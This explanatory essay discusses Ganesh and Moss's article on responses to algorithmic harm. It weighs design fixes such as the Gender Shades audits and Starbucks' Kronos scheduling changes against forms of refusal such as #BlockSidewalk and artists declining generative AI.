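# Maya Indira Ganesh and Emanuel Moss on resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms

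## The article and its question: who decides what counts as a harm

An algorithmic harm is a setback to people's interests that comes from the design, deployment or use of an automated system. A welfare office's software may bill a claimant for money they do not owe, or a hiring tool may mark down women. In 2022 Maya Indira Ganesh and Emanuel Moss published an article on how people respond to such harms, *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms: Varieties of 'knowledge projects'*, in *Media International Australia* (volume 183, pages 90 to 106). Ganesh and Moss ask who gets to say that something is a harm and what counts as resisting it, a question that comes before any search for remedies. The account below is based on the article's abstract, the special issue editors' introduction, and papers that summarise or quote the article.

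Ganesh came to the question from activism. According to the University of Cambridge's page *Maya Indira Ganesh*, Ganesh spent more than a decade on research and campaigning on gender justice, security and free expression online, then did a doctorate on the ethics of self-driving cars. In 2022 Ganesh was an assistant teaching professor at Cambridge and co-directed a master's course in AI ethics. Ganesh is now a senior research fellow and associate director at the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Moss is an anthropologist of data science. The profile *Emanuel Moss*, from Moss's time as a doctoral student in New York, quotes Moss's interest in the field "as a mode of knowledge production". In 2019 Moss co-wrote "Owning Ethics", a paper on how Silicon Valley made ethics part of the corporation. In early 2022 Moss worked at Cornell Tech and the research institute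 Data & Society, according to the author list of Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Moss's own page, *Emanuel Moss, PhD*, now lists posts at Intel Labs and the University of Virginia.

### Machine bias, fair machine learning and ethical AI

These are the banners, named in the abstract, under which companies, academics, activists and policy groups have worked against algorithmic harm.

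"Machine bias" means that a system's errors or decisions harm some groups more than others. The newsroom ProPublica used the term as the title of its 2016 investigation into software that predicts which defendants will commit further crimes. *From access and transparency to refusal* (James, Hynes and colleagues, 2023) cites this as a case of racial bias in the courts. *Introduction to Algorithmic Antagonisms* (Heemsbergen, Treré and Pereira, 2022) opens with a British example. When the pandemic stopped the final school exams of 2020, the exams regulator used an automated process to estimate pupils' marks. The process raised marks at private schools and lowered those of poorer pupils and pupils at government schools. Hundreds of students protested outside the education department.

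Fair machine learning is the research field that turns this kind of complaint into something measurable. A researcher picks a statistical standard, such as equal error rates across groups, tests a system against it, and adjusts the data or the model until the gap closes. Suppose a court's tool wrongly flags as dangerous 40 of every 100 harmless Black defendants and 20 of every 100 harmless white ones. By this standard the harm is the 20-point gap. A tool that wrongly flagged 30 in each group would pass, and the people it still flagged wrongly would not show up in the measure at all. (Other standards would count them. The choice of standard is itself a decision about what the harm is.)

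"Ethical AI" is the vaguest of these labels. It covers codes of principles and promises about how an organisation will build or use AI, such as telling people when software has made a decision about them and explaining how.

### How a description of a harm picks the remedy

In the abstract, Ganesh and Moss write that such movements have "discursive implications for what constitutes harm", meaning that the way people in them talk affects what other people recognise as a harm.

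Roughly, the argument is that before anyone can act on a harm, somebody has to describe it and support the description with evidence that other people will accept. Some people can produce that evidence far more easily than others. A company holds the records of its own system and a researcher can run tests, while a student with a bad mark mostly has only their own account. The description then suggests a remedy. If the trouble with the British exam marks was a biased model, correcting the model is a reasonable response, but it hardly addresses the objection that a regulator let software settle teenagers' chances of university. So the people whose description prevails largely determine the remedy before any debate about remedies begins. Once a company has carried out a remedy, it can report that it found and solved the problem, which makes the original description look right.

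On this view, a movement against algorithmic harm is also a contest over knowledge. "Knowledge project" can reasonably be read as an organised effort to establish what counts as a harm and as a response to it.

Ganesh and Moss think large technology companies have been winning the contest over what counts as a harm. Heemsbergen and colleagues report their argument that bias, fair machine learning and ethical AI have become the dominant ways to criticise algorithms, and that these "validate only particular types of harm". According to Connor Wright's 2022 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which shares the article's title, early money from Silicon Valley turned fairness and ethics from parts of a good life into parts of AI development, and the industry became the judge of ethical disputes. When an algorithm went wrong, people then asked how it had been unfair, but seldom why it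 was being used at all.

A workshop that Data & Society held in March 2022, *The social life of algorithmic harms*, offers some support. The organisers wrote that privacy and unfairness had received "the lion's share of attention" in AI governance, and gave them as examples of problems for which developers can most readily find technical solutions. But Data & Society is Moss's own institute, and no count of papers or policies backs the organisers' judgement. Even without companies steering it, attention may go to whatever researchers can measure, and a gap between two groups is easy to measure.

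The ProPublica case also complicates the argument, because a newsroom, not a technology company, made that bias public. Outsiders can evidently name a harm and get it recognized as one. It seems safer to claim only that companies have a large say in which of these harms lead to change, and in what kind of change that is.

### What it takes to document a harm

Wright says the article discusses the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, an open online spreadsheet of things that have gone wrong with AI. The repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and grew into a public-interest resource independent of government and industry. That history illustrates the article's point in a small way. Many cases belong on both a list of reputational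 risks and a public-interest list, but the public-interest list ought to also include harms to people that don't embarrass any organisation.

Documenting a harm in a database means fitting it into a set of fields. In 2022 an AIAAIC entry had fields for an identifying number, a description, the year, the country, the sector and the system's operator, according to a comparison of three databases in *Why We Need to Know More* (2022). The AI Incident Database, a similar project, had separate fields for the system's developer and for the party responsible. The AI Incident Database's fields are more useful to anyone who wants to know which firms build harmful tools, as opposed to which organisations run them.

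Wright stresses that "all AI issues are mentioned" in the spreadsheet, because a hand-picked few would give some kinds of knowledge more weight than others. The worry is sound, but the repository is more selective than Wright suggests. AIAAIC says on its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, that it will review every entry against set criteria and is particularly interested in cases of "demonstrable harm" and those where secrecy about a system fed a controversy. Its definition of an incident, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), requires a sudden event that "becomes public". Slow harms can still enter as "issues", but harms that never become public are harder to include. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counts 411 issues and 1,009 incidents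 in the repository as of September 2024.

A good deal of selection happens before any editor sees a case. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) divides the path into a database into four filters:

- Detection: the harm happens and somebody can notice it.
- Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
- Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
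- Capture: the database picks the record up.

The biases at these stages multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the four filters and another has a 50% chance. About 66% of the first kind would reach the database and about 6% of the second, so two equally common harms would appear in the records at a ratio of more than ten to one. Under the framework, sudden, dramatic harms to vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking people are among the most likely to be recorded, such as a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States. One of the article's own cases, which Wright retells, would be hard to record because of the attribution stage. Scheduling software gave a single mother an early shift, but the lack of affordable housing near childcare also contributed to the harm.

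Researchers who work with the AI Incident Database describe similar gaps. The database depends on media reports, almost all of them in English, and journalists favor surprising and controversial stories, so *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns against treating it as a map of the harms that occur. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking actors, including AI companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) suggests that reviewers' politics, gender or nationality may also affect which incidents they accept and how they classify them, although this is an inference from how the databases work and not a measured effect.

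Such omissions can carry over into taxonomies of harm. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), including AIAAIC's Charlie Pownall, drew on a large repository of documented incidents to build a list of harm types. They hope campaigners, policymakers and product teams will use it to recognise harms. They also drew on existing taxonomies and consulted experts, which should catch some of what the incident records miss. Still, a harm that the filters exclude is less likely to become a category, and a harm without a category is harder to report.

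### Three kinds of response

Ganesh and Moss offer a "loose categorization" of responses to algorithmic harm. In *The technologies of all dead generations*, Tarnoff uses face recognition to explain the law professor Frank Pasquale's distinction between critics who want to improve a system and critics who ask whether anyone should use it.

Ganesh and Moss call the dominant response to algorithmic harms "filtering up". A large technology company receives a complaint and turns it into a design fix, a change to the data, model or interface that is supposed to remove the harm while keeping the system. For example, when critics show that face recognition works badly on faces that are not white, the company retrains it on a wider range of faces.

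Other advocates and scholars start from the lived experience of the people affected. They treat algorithmic systems as socio-technical, meaning that the systems combine people, institutions and technology. For face recognition, they would ask what happens to a person after the camera finds a match. That depends on the police and the courts as much as on the software, so a more accurate camera may not change what happens. These critics can still accept that the system will exist, perhaps under very different rules.

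Refusal means declining a system, or the terms on which it is offered, and asking whether it should exist or be used at all. In Tarnoff's retelling, Pasquale asks why the goal should be to include more people in face recognition if it often serves oppression. Ganesh and Moss connect refusal with feminist organising, with decolonial thought (which challenges the forms of power and knowledge that colonial rule left behind) and with New Luddism, the view that a technology deserves a place only if it benefits society and people have power over it. In a passage that James and colleagues quote, Ganesh and Moss write that refusal draws attention to "the quality and experiences of life under conditions beholden to algorithmic logics".

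Work can move between the categories, which may be why Ganesh and Moss call the scheme loose. A study can begin as critical scholarship and become a design fix once a company adopts the part it can use. The categories therefore describe what becomes of a complaint as well as who makes it. According to the abstract, three case studies follow large companies' responses to harms that marginalised groups had documented, and Ganesh and Moss conclude from them that "harms are valued differently".

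Wright's summary reduces the scheme to two camps: resistance is what Big Tech does about harms, and refusal is what outsiders do. The abstract's phrase "Big Tech's resistance" gives this reading some support. But the complaints that reach the companies start with people outside them, and if we treat resistance as the companies' own from the outset, we won't think to ask which parts of a complaint were lost on the way. The critical advocates don't fit either camp. Wright mentions activist technologists who want political change instead of modified systems, but can place them only under refusal, though wanting political change around a system is different from wanting the system gone. Insiders can also refuse, and James and colleagues count among them the Google employees who walked out to demand an end to military, immigration and policing contracts.

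A two-way split can work if it divides people by what they want, not where they are employed. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) separates repairing a harm from refusing a system, and observes that repair offers little to critics who object to the system's existence.

### The special issue on algorithmic antagonisms

Heemsbergen and colleagues, who edited the special issue in which the article appeared, were mainly interested in a different subject, "algorithmic antagonisms". By this they mean people using algorithms tactically to shift power within a system that they go on living with. Their simplest example is a web address that forces Facebook to show posts in chronological order. Another is Zoomescaper, a website that adds the sound of a crying baby or a choppy connection to a user's audio, giving them an excuse to leave a video meeting. The issue also covers Chinese food-delivery riders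 who compare notes in private chat groups and game the algorithms that assign their work.

Ganesh and Moss fit a little awkwardly in this group. The editors present their article as a test of the "tactical limits of refusal" and value its examples of activist and artistic practice. But a rider who games a delivery app has neither refused to use it nor asked the company to fix it. This kind of tactical use does not clearly fit the article's typology, and some later authors use the word "resistance" only for this sort of evasion.

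But it can end the same way as a complaint that filters up. The editors' longest example is DoNotPay, a service whose software bots contest parking tickets and file small claims against companies. It was free at first, but by 2021 it cost $12 every three months, and investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had valued it at $210 million. Heemsbergen and colleagues see it as both rejecting the data economy and becoming part of it.

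## Design fixes: the case for them and the case against

The case for repairing an algorithmic system is mostly practical. If someone can measure a fault, an engineer can usually reduce it. When a company corrects its software, the correction reaches everyone who uses it, including people who never complained. A driver locked out of work by a faulty identity check also needs a better check right away, even if other parts of the job should change too.

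### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known success for repair concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Neither the abstract of Ganesh and Moss's article nor Wright's summary mentions this case.

Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a US House committee that she founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, after facial analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Her best-known study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. In two existing test sets, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well on them and still fail on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland,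 Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type, and the researchers compared the classifiers' results for darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men.

Overall, the products were right 87.9% to 93.7% of the time, which a company could have used to justify selling them. But they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but more than 60% of the errors. The pattern held when Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality and included both lighter and darker faces. They ran this check because the African portraits varied more in pose and lighting, which might have explained the gap.

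The three companies received the results privately in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three had released new versions.

| Company | Error rate for darker women, 2017 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
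| Face++ | 34.5% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Error for darker women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, and no group did worse. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. That suggests that publicly naming companies made a difference, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody had run the test on either company in 2017 and they may have been improving too.

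Later findings are more mixed. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) reports that Microsoft's classifier got 98.22% of one set of photographs right. It also found that the commercial products still showed disparities on pictures of cricketers from the global North, from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++. Gains in gender classification also don't automatically carry over to other tasks. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) credits the audits with real improvements, but cites a large US government test of face recognition in which false positive rates differed between groups by orders of magnitude.

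Researchers have kept refining the method. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) treats unbalanced data as a main cause of the gaps and narrows them by reweighting the data and penalising unequal error rates during training. *CIFA* (2026) warns that a demographically balanced test can still miss faults that appear only when a trait such as skin tone combines with some feature of the image. It proposes fixing the faults an audit finds and then repeating the same audit.

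Two of the three companies decided to drop or scale back the products they had improved. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM no longer makes facial recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification from faces in 2023.

### Filtering up and the "broken part"

In Ganesh and Moss's terms, the new versions released in 2018 look like a complaint that filtered up and became a design fix. Buolamwini and Gebru started with several worries, including that American police subject Black people to face recognition searches more often than others. They also thought accountability should include consent and redress, though they did not study either. The complaint that reached the companies was only about an error gap on a single task, and closing that gap did not change whom the police search for.

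The test also had to use the products' own gender categories. All three classifiers labeled people as male or female, and Buolamwini and Gebru used the same two labels, though they called this view of gender reductionist. A product could therefore get a perfect score and still misclassify anyone who is neither male nor female.

Even when a company and its auditors agree on a measure, the result depends on which answers they count. After the audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Neither figure is false, but IBM's makes the harm look about a fifth as large.

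This is roughly what the special issue's editors, Heemsbergen and colleagues, mean when they summarise Ganesh and Moss as saying that large companies respond to harm "and by doing so define it". A company can learn from the audit's figures how unequally its classifier treats people, but not why anyone should be guessing strangers' gender from photographs in the first place.

In Wright's summary of *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms*, the "broken part fallacy" is the mistake of treating a harm with social causes as a fault in one component, replacing that component and expecting the harm to stop. Ganesh and Moss write that the social side of such harms is "not fully addressed by re-design alone". Events in the months after Gender Shades also offer some support for Wright's point that the industry became the judge of ethical disputes. Microsoft set up an internal committee on AI and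 ethics in March 2018, and IBM published its own principles on trust and transparency in May. Both may have done some good, but each company was setting the terms on which it would judge itself.

I would not push this too far against the auditors, though.

Gebru worked at Microsoft Research while auditing a Microsoft product, so she was both an employee and a critic of the company. People who repair systems can share much of Ganesh and Moss's suspicion of the companies that own them. Buolamwini told Congress about "corporate hostility" to research on bias, asked it to protect the independence of ethics research, and wanted outside testing and regulation in addition to companies' own efforts.

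### The Kronos scheduler at Starbucks

The broken-part argument is easier to judge when the software was plainly only part of the problem. Ganesh and Moss discuss Kronos, a program Starbucks used to assign shifts. In Wright's retelling, the program assigned a single mother an 8 am shift, so she got up at 5 am for a three-hour journey to childcare and then to work. The abstract does not name its three recent cases, and Wright does not say whether Kronos is one of them.

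The details match a story that Jodi Kantor reported in the New York Times in August 2014. New America's *How Unpredictable Schedules Take a Toll on Families* (2014) gives Kantor's account of it. Jannette Navarro was a 22-year-old barista with a four-year-old son. Getting from home to day care to work took a mile-long walk, two trolleys and a bus. Some weeks she got the 40 hours she needed, and other weeks she got far fewer. When business was slow, managers could send workers home early, and a parent who had already paid for childcare lost both the wages and the fee. According to The Huffington Post, Navarro earned $9 an hour and usually learned her schedule about three days ahead.

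The software made this kind of scheduling easy. Ben-Ishai, in *Starbucks' Scheduling Changes are a Start, But We Need Public Policies*, explains that programs like Kronos let managers change shifts almost immediately when demand, the weather or a delivery changes. The City of Seattle's *Scheduling in Seattle* gives the economic reason for doing so. An employer cannot know in advance how many customers will come, and waiting to promise hours shifts the risk of a quiet day from the employer to its workers.

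Starbucks responded within a day of the article. CNNMoney (2014) reports that the company promised to update its scheduling software, post schedules at least a week ahead and stop giving anyone a closing shift followed by an opening one. It also offered workers who commuted more than an hour a transfer to a closer store. A spokesman said that Navarro now had a predictable 40 hours a week. He acknowledged that workers had complained about scheduling before, and said the company had already been working on changes but had sped them up because of the article.

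These changes could help a good deal. With a week's notice, a parent can book childcare or sign up for a class, and steady hours make it possible to budget for rent. The transfer offer also went beyond changing the software. But notice does not make an 8 am shift start any later, and few childcare centres are open at the hours that some shifts require. A closer store would shorten the trip from day care to work, but not the trip from home to day care. Navarro qualified for subsidised childcare, which reduced the cost but not the distance. The package did not change rents or the $9 wage.

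It also left managers in charge of the hours. The Huffington Post noted that store managers would have to carry out the new rules, and that some workers feared losing shifts if they complained. A year later, an advocacy group surveyed workers for the Center for Popular Democracy's *The Grind* (2015) and concluded that the company was not keeping its promises because it put holding down labour costs first. One in four of the 200 employees surveyed said that back-to-back closing and opening shifts continued, according to Restaurant Business. Almost half got their schedules a week or less in advance, according to Time's *Starbucks Hasn't Met Employee Promises, Report Says* (2015). HR Dive reports that a Starbucks spokeswoman disputed the findings, saying that every barista should be getting at least ten days' notice and that the results "don't line up" with what the company had seen.

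A survey of 200 people by a campaigning organisation is not strong evidence of how common the problem was across 130,000 workers, but the explanation for the problem is plausible. Business Insider's *Starbucks managers are standing in the way of making things better* (2015), drawing on the New York Times, says that managers had tight labour budgets and incentives to understaff their stores. These pressures give managers a reason to keep schedules loose whatever the software allows.

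The companies in these two cases have different incentives. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women is a better product, so Microsoft could gain by fixing the harm, whereas predictable hours cost a store money on quiet days. This difference is probably a better guide to which design fixes will last than anything about the software, and it may be part of what Ganesh and Moss mean when they say that harms are valued differently.

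### When a fix gets in the way

Still, a fix that leaves the deeper causes alone can be well worth having. Navarro was better off with 40 steady hours than without them, even with the same journey. A fix that falls short of larger change counts against repair only if it makes that change less likely.

This could happen if the fix ends the complaint. Starbucks gave regular hours to the worker whose story had embarrassed it, and if public attention had stopped there, her co-workers would have lost their best example. That does not seem to have happened. Surveyors and reporters came back the next year, and Ben-Ishai treated the company's changes as a start and called for public policy. New America notes that Democrats in Congress had already introduced a scheduling bill that summer and that San Francisco and Vermont had recently passed laws protecting workers' right to ask for predictable or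 flexible schedules. We can't know whether Congress would have done more if Starbucks had done nothing.

Pressure for larger change can also produce repairs. In an interview with Fortune (2024), a Starbucks worker said that broken machines used to pile up at his store, but that after the staff filed to form a union, management worked to fix everything quickly. This is one worker's account, and it concerns coffee equipment rather than algorithms, but it suggests that people don't always have to choose between asking for a repair and asking for power.

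A more serious danger is that the fix removes the argument a campaign depends on. Campaigners who oppose police face recognition because it misidentifies Black people have a strong case, but it weakens with each update unless they also object to the surveillance itself. The error rates seem to have helped campaigners with and without that broader objection. Civil rights groups and a US senator cited Gender Shades when they challenged police use of face recognition. The fixes did not prevent IBM, Microsoft and Amazon from all saying two years later, in 2020, that they would stop or pause sales to police, though the protests after the murder of George Floyd probably mattered more than any audit.

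Repair can also create new harms. To make its face analysis less biased, IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr, without giving them a chance to agree. The gap in error rates narrowed partly through harm to people who had never used the product, and an audit of those rates would not have shown that harm.

### Benjamin's question about inclusion

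Ruha Benjamin, who writes on race and technology, raises a harder objection that applies even to a fix that works perfectly. James and colleagues quote Benjamin's response to Buolamwini's call for "full spectrum inclusion". Benjamin grants that inclusion and accuracy are worthy goals in the abstract, but asks what it means to become more accurately identifiable "in an unjust set of social relations". If police use cameras to watch a neighbourhood unfairly, cameras that recognise its residents better may make their lives worse.

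James and colleagues see the same problem in other offers of inclusion. New York installed street kiosks, promising free, fast internet to poorer neighbourhoods. One critic they cite argues that the kiosks' real purpose was to collect users' data and make money from it.

A defender of repair can reply that a system that works badly on some people is usually used on them anyway. Police were already using face recognition to search for Black Americans more often than for others, while the software was worse at telling them apart. Police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after a face recognition system misidentified him, and a more accurate system might have prevented the arrest.

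The reply is even stronger where recognition gives people something they want. Buolamwini's testimony describes Uber's identity check, which compares a driver's selfie with the photograph on file. William Fambrough sued the company in 2019, alleging that the check failed to recognise his dark skin and that Uber then deactivated his account. A transgender driver reported having to pull over and lose earning time for more than 100 checks in 18 months, and then being suspended because the photographs did not match. Buolamwini calls this extra work "exclusion overhead". These drivers might reasonably want Uber to drop the check altogether, but until it does, they are better off with a check that works, so it would be odd to tell them that being recognised is a trap.

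The reply is weaker for police searches, because accuracy can change how often people use a system. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches a year and 5% point to the wrong person, so it wrongly identifies 50 people. An update that cuts the error rate to 0.5% reduces that number to 5. If the force then trusts the software enough to run 10,000 searches, it wrongly identifies 50 people again. It also correctly identifies thousands more people, some of whom it may have had no good reason to look for. The fix would have helped only if something other than the software had limited the number of searches.

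## Refusal: its forms, its grounds and who can afford it

Only a law, a court or the force itself can cap the number of face searches police run, and some campaigners want no searches at all. James and colleagues report that grassroots campaigns have persuaded some local governments to suspend face recognition altogether. People in such a campaign could object even if they accepted every figure in a company's latest audit.

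*Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms* traces refusal to feminist organising, decolonial thought and New Luddism. These traditions overlap, but each starts from a different complaint and has its own idea of what should replace the systems it rejects.

### Feminist, decolonial and Luddite grounds

In August 2019 Marika Cifor and Patricia Garcia brought feminist data scholars together for a workshop at the University of Michigan, where ten of them wrote the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (Cifor, Garcia, Cowan and colleagues, 2019). The manifesto pairs each of its ten refusals with a commitment.

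The first refusal in the Feminist Data Manifest-No concerns the same question as Ganesh and Moss's article. It rejects the assumption that the risks and harms of data "mean the same thing for everyone, everywhere, at every time", and commits to acknowledging how past violence and exploitation have left some communities more vulnerable. The manifesto also rejects the idea that data systems are too technical for the people affected to understand. It refuses research "about" minoritised people and promises work with and for them. It still supports using data, but only with people's consent, and researchers would retire the data once it stopped serving the people it came from. The last commitment is to enter compromised institutions, including universities and industry, in order to subvert them.

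Decolonial writers ask who governs. Some use "data colonialism" for the way companies take data from people's lives, much as colonial powers took land and resources. James and colleagues give the example of "community mapping" projects in poorer countries, which collect information from residents but largely leave them out of decisions. *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism* draws its alternative from anticolonial movements, which treated self-governance in everyday life as both their method and their goal. It also warns against applying the language of military conquest too loosely to data.

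Milan (2024), in *Resistance in the data-driven society*, describes "epistemic disobedience", in which colonised peoples stop treating Western views as the standard and assert their own ways of knowing. Charitsis, Laamanen and Lehtiniemi (2024), in *Towards Algorithmic Luddism*, draw on Audra Simpson's work to describe refusal in this tradition as challenging one political authority while asserting a separate sovereignty. A positive example is Te Hiku Media's Māori speech-recognition tool, which Ruth and Meyers (2026), in *Tech Futures*, say rests on the community's consent and interest.

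People with decolonial aims don't always leave the big platforms, however. *Disrupting the colonial algorithm* (Fredericks, Nguyen and Ansell, 2021), published in the same journal volume as Ganesh and Moss's article, describes Indigenous Australians who increasingly use social media to show how colonialism still oppresses them. They need an audience, which they would lose by refusing to use these platforms.

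New Luddism takes its name from English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. Sadowski (2021), in *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too*, argues that they are wrongly remembered as afraid of progress. They chose targets by how the owner treated workers, so in a factory that held several owners' machines, they broke some and spared others. One of their targets, the gig mill, had been in use for more than a century. Charitsis and colleagues add that the weavers first petitioned the factory owners and the government, and proposed taxes on technology and other work for people who lost their jobs, but got no response.

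A modern Luddite, in Sadowski's sense, refuses technology that owners use to take power from workers and users. Sadowski wants democratic control instead, with public institutions managing data as a collective good and antitrust law breaking up the largest technology companies. Of the three traditions, this one seems to leave the most room for repair, since a system may stay if it benefits society and people have power over it. But someone has to judge the benefit, which again raises the question of who decides.

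Charitsis and colleagues also revive Langdon Winner's idea of "epistemological Luddism", which connects refusal to the article's phrase "knowledge projects". It means taking a technology apart, or disconnecting from it, to learn what it has been doing. A school that switched off its attendance software for a term would find out which tasks depended on it, who missed it and who was relieved, none of which it could learn from an audit of the software's error rate.

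### Small acts of refusal

Wright's summary of *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms* quotes two "small acts of refusal": keeping private parts of life offline, and using an anonymous social media account to talk to a few confidants, which the article calls "Small Twitter". Wright says that people who do this refuse "notions of scale and connection". He adds the condition that people must be able to stay out of Big Tech's world and still have a place in society.

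People on Small Twitter still use Twitter and refuse only to address a large audience under their real names. Charitsis and colleagues are sceptical of this kind of self-protection because it leaves the system as it was, makes each person responsible for their own safety, and works best for people who already have the skills. Milan is more generous and counts even uncoordinated acts, such as hiding your face from a camera, as resistance with a political intent. They are partly talking about different things, since an act can have a political intent and still change nothing.

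Small, fairly private acts of refusal, such as using an assumed name online, can also depend on many people complaining in public. In 2014, Facebook strictly enforced its rule that users register under their legal names, and people with assumed names risked losing them. According to Milan, an uproar forced the company to accommodate transgender users and others who were afraid to use their legal names.

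### Access, transparency and refusal

James and colleagues turn refusal into a position on public policy. They compare three responses to governments' use of algorithms:

- Access and inclusion: bring more people into digital services.
- Transparency: tell people how the systems work and when an algorithm has made a decision about them.
- Data justice, abolition and refusal: start with the people a system affects, and ask whether it should be there.

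They think the third is the most promising. Access and transparency come from older values of public administration, and in their view a government can provide both without changing who holds power. Their argument against access, like the one against design fixes, is that being included in an unjust system may not help.

Their case against transparency is that knowing about a decision doesn't give anyone the power to change it. European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions, but a benefit claimant might receive a clear explanation and still have nowhere else to apply. Some machine-learning systems also produce results that no official can explain, and contracts between governments and private suppliers can hide much more.

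The argument is persuasive about transparency on its own, but ranking the two makes them look more like rivals than they are. People can't refuse a system they have never heard of, and someone who contests a decision needs to know how the office reached it.

### #BlockSidewalk in Toronto

James and colleagues' main example of refusal "from the ground up" is the campaign against a plan to turn part of Toronto's dockside into a model "smart city". Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced the plan in 2017. It wanted to install standard mounts in public spaces for devices such as traffic counters and air-quality monitors, and promised to make the data public so that companies and residents could build new tools with it.

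During the consultations that followed, about 30 residents formed #BlockSidewalk, which grew to more than 1,000 people and many organisations. One activist said the aim was to "put No on the table". Consultations usually ask people how a project should look, and the campaigners wanted people to be able to reject it altogether. They worried about privacy, but in 2019 they said the dispute was just as much about "privatization and corporate control", which better data protection would not have settled.

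Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, after more than a year of campaigning, citing business concerns related to the pandemic. James and colleagues write that the campaign successfully blocked the company, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The pandemic may have been a convenient excuse, or it may have been enough to end the project by itself. The campaign could also have helped by delaying the project, since a company can drop a plan more easily than a half-built neighbourhood, but this is a guess.

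James and colleagues also say that even a fully transparent project would not have given Toronto's residents the city they wanted. But refusers, like companies, can speak for people who never asked them to. Although a thousand people is a large campaign, it is a small part of Toronto's population, and other residents may have liked the plan or not cared.

### Robodebt and the opt-out button

Sidewalk Labs was fairly safe to oppose because nobody yet depended on it for rent or food. Welfare claimants are in a different position. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, officially the Income Compliance Program, was an automated system for finding and recovering overpaid benefits. James and colleagues explain that it calculated debts using inaccurate averaging, and that people had to prove the debts wrong through cumbersome online portals. If they didn't respond, the government could take the money from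 their income or send private debt collectors. They could appeal, but the government automatically recovered money from former claimants while their appeals were pending. The scheme went through several inquiries before it was ruled unlawful.

Under Robodebt, a person could refuse a debt they did not owe and still end up paying it. The scheme is also evidence against the idea that public control is enough to prevent such harm, because an elected government ran it.

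Cifor and colleagues admit that not everyone can refuse safely, so in their manifesto they commit to making "no" a real option in every online interaction. But James and colleagues warn that companies and states could adopt the language of refusal, decide when people may use it, and dismiss critics by saying that anyone could "just say no". A company could put an opt-out button on every page and announce that it had met the manifesto's demand. A job site, for example, might let applicants decline automated screening, but those who did would miss out on most of the posts because recruiters would read their applications three weeks later.

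James and colleagues answer both worries by arguing that refusal has to be collective. They mean people building solidarity within and across institutions, including people with more power than those a system harms most, rather than one person quitting Facebook. They call this collective form "second-hand refusal", a term they trace to Ruha Benjamin. Swedish workers, for instance, went on strike and ended a plan to automate decisions about social benefits.

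That reply works quite well against the opt-out button, which people can only use one at a time and which can't satisfy a group that wants nobody to be subject to the system. Opting out individually may not even protect the person who does it. Charitsis and colleagues mention credit scores that cover whole neighbourhoods, and a household that withheld its data would still live with its neighbourhood's score.

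Refusal is a weaker answer to Robodebt because most claimants lack the leverage that striking workers get from withholding labour the state needs. Claimants are also harder to organise. Charitsis and colleagues note that the British pupils who got the 2020 exam algorithm dropped had a shared identity and a physical place to gather, unlike gig workers, who are scattered and deal with a platform individually. Welfare claimants are probably closer to the gig workers. James and colleagues say they have yet to find widespread collective refusal in social welfare, the area they care about most. For now, people who depend on benefits mostly have to hope that someone in a safer position will refuse for them.

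### Artists who refuse generative AI

Two interview studies from 2026 show in more detail what refusing involves. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024, for about an hour each. They recruited through Reddit and Twitter and asked for positive as well as negative views of generative AI. Eight of the 15 never used it, and nine disliked or strongly disliked it.

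Many of the artists objected that companies had trained models on people's art without consent, and that employers would use the models to replace artists. Some said they deliberately avoided using the models and saw this as loyalty to other artists. One felt guilty for once asking a chatbot to explain a technical concept. Another had stopped putting art online and now shares it only in person, which keeps it away from companies collecting training data but also means few people see it. This artist didn't trust opt-outs, because nobody can check whether a company respects them. Others refused only some uses. A science-fiction writer, for example, would never let AI write a story but used it to edit pitch letters.

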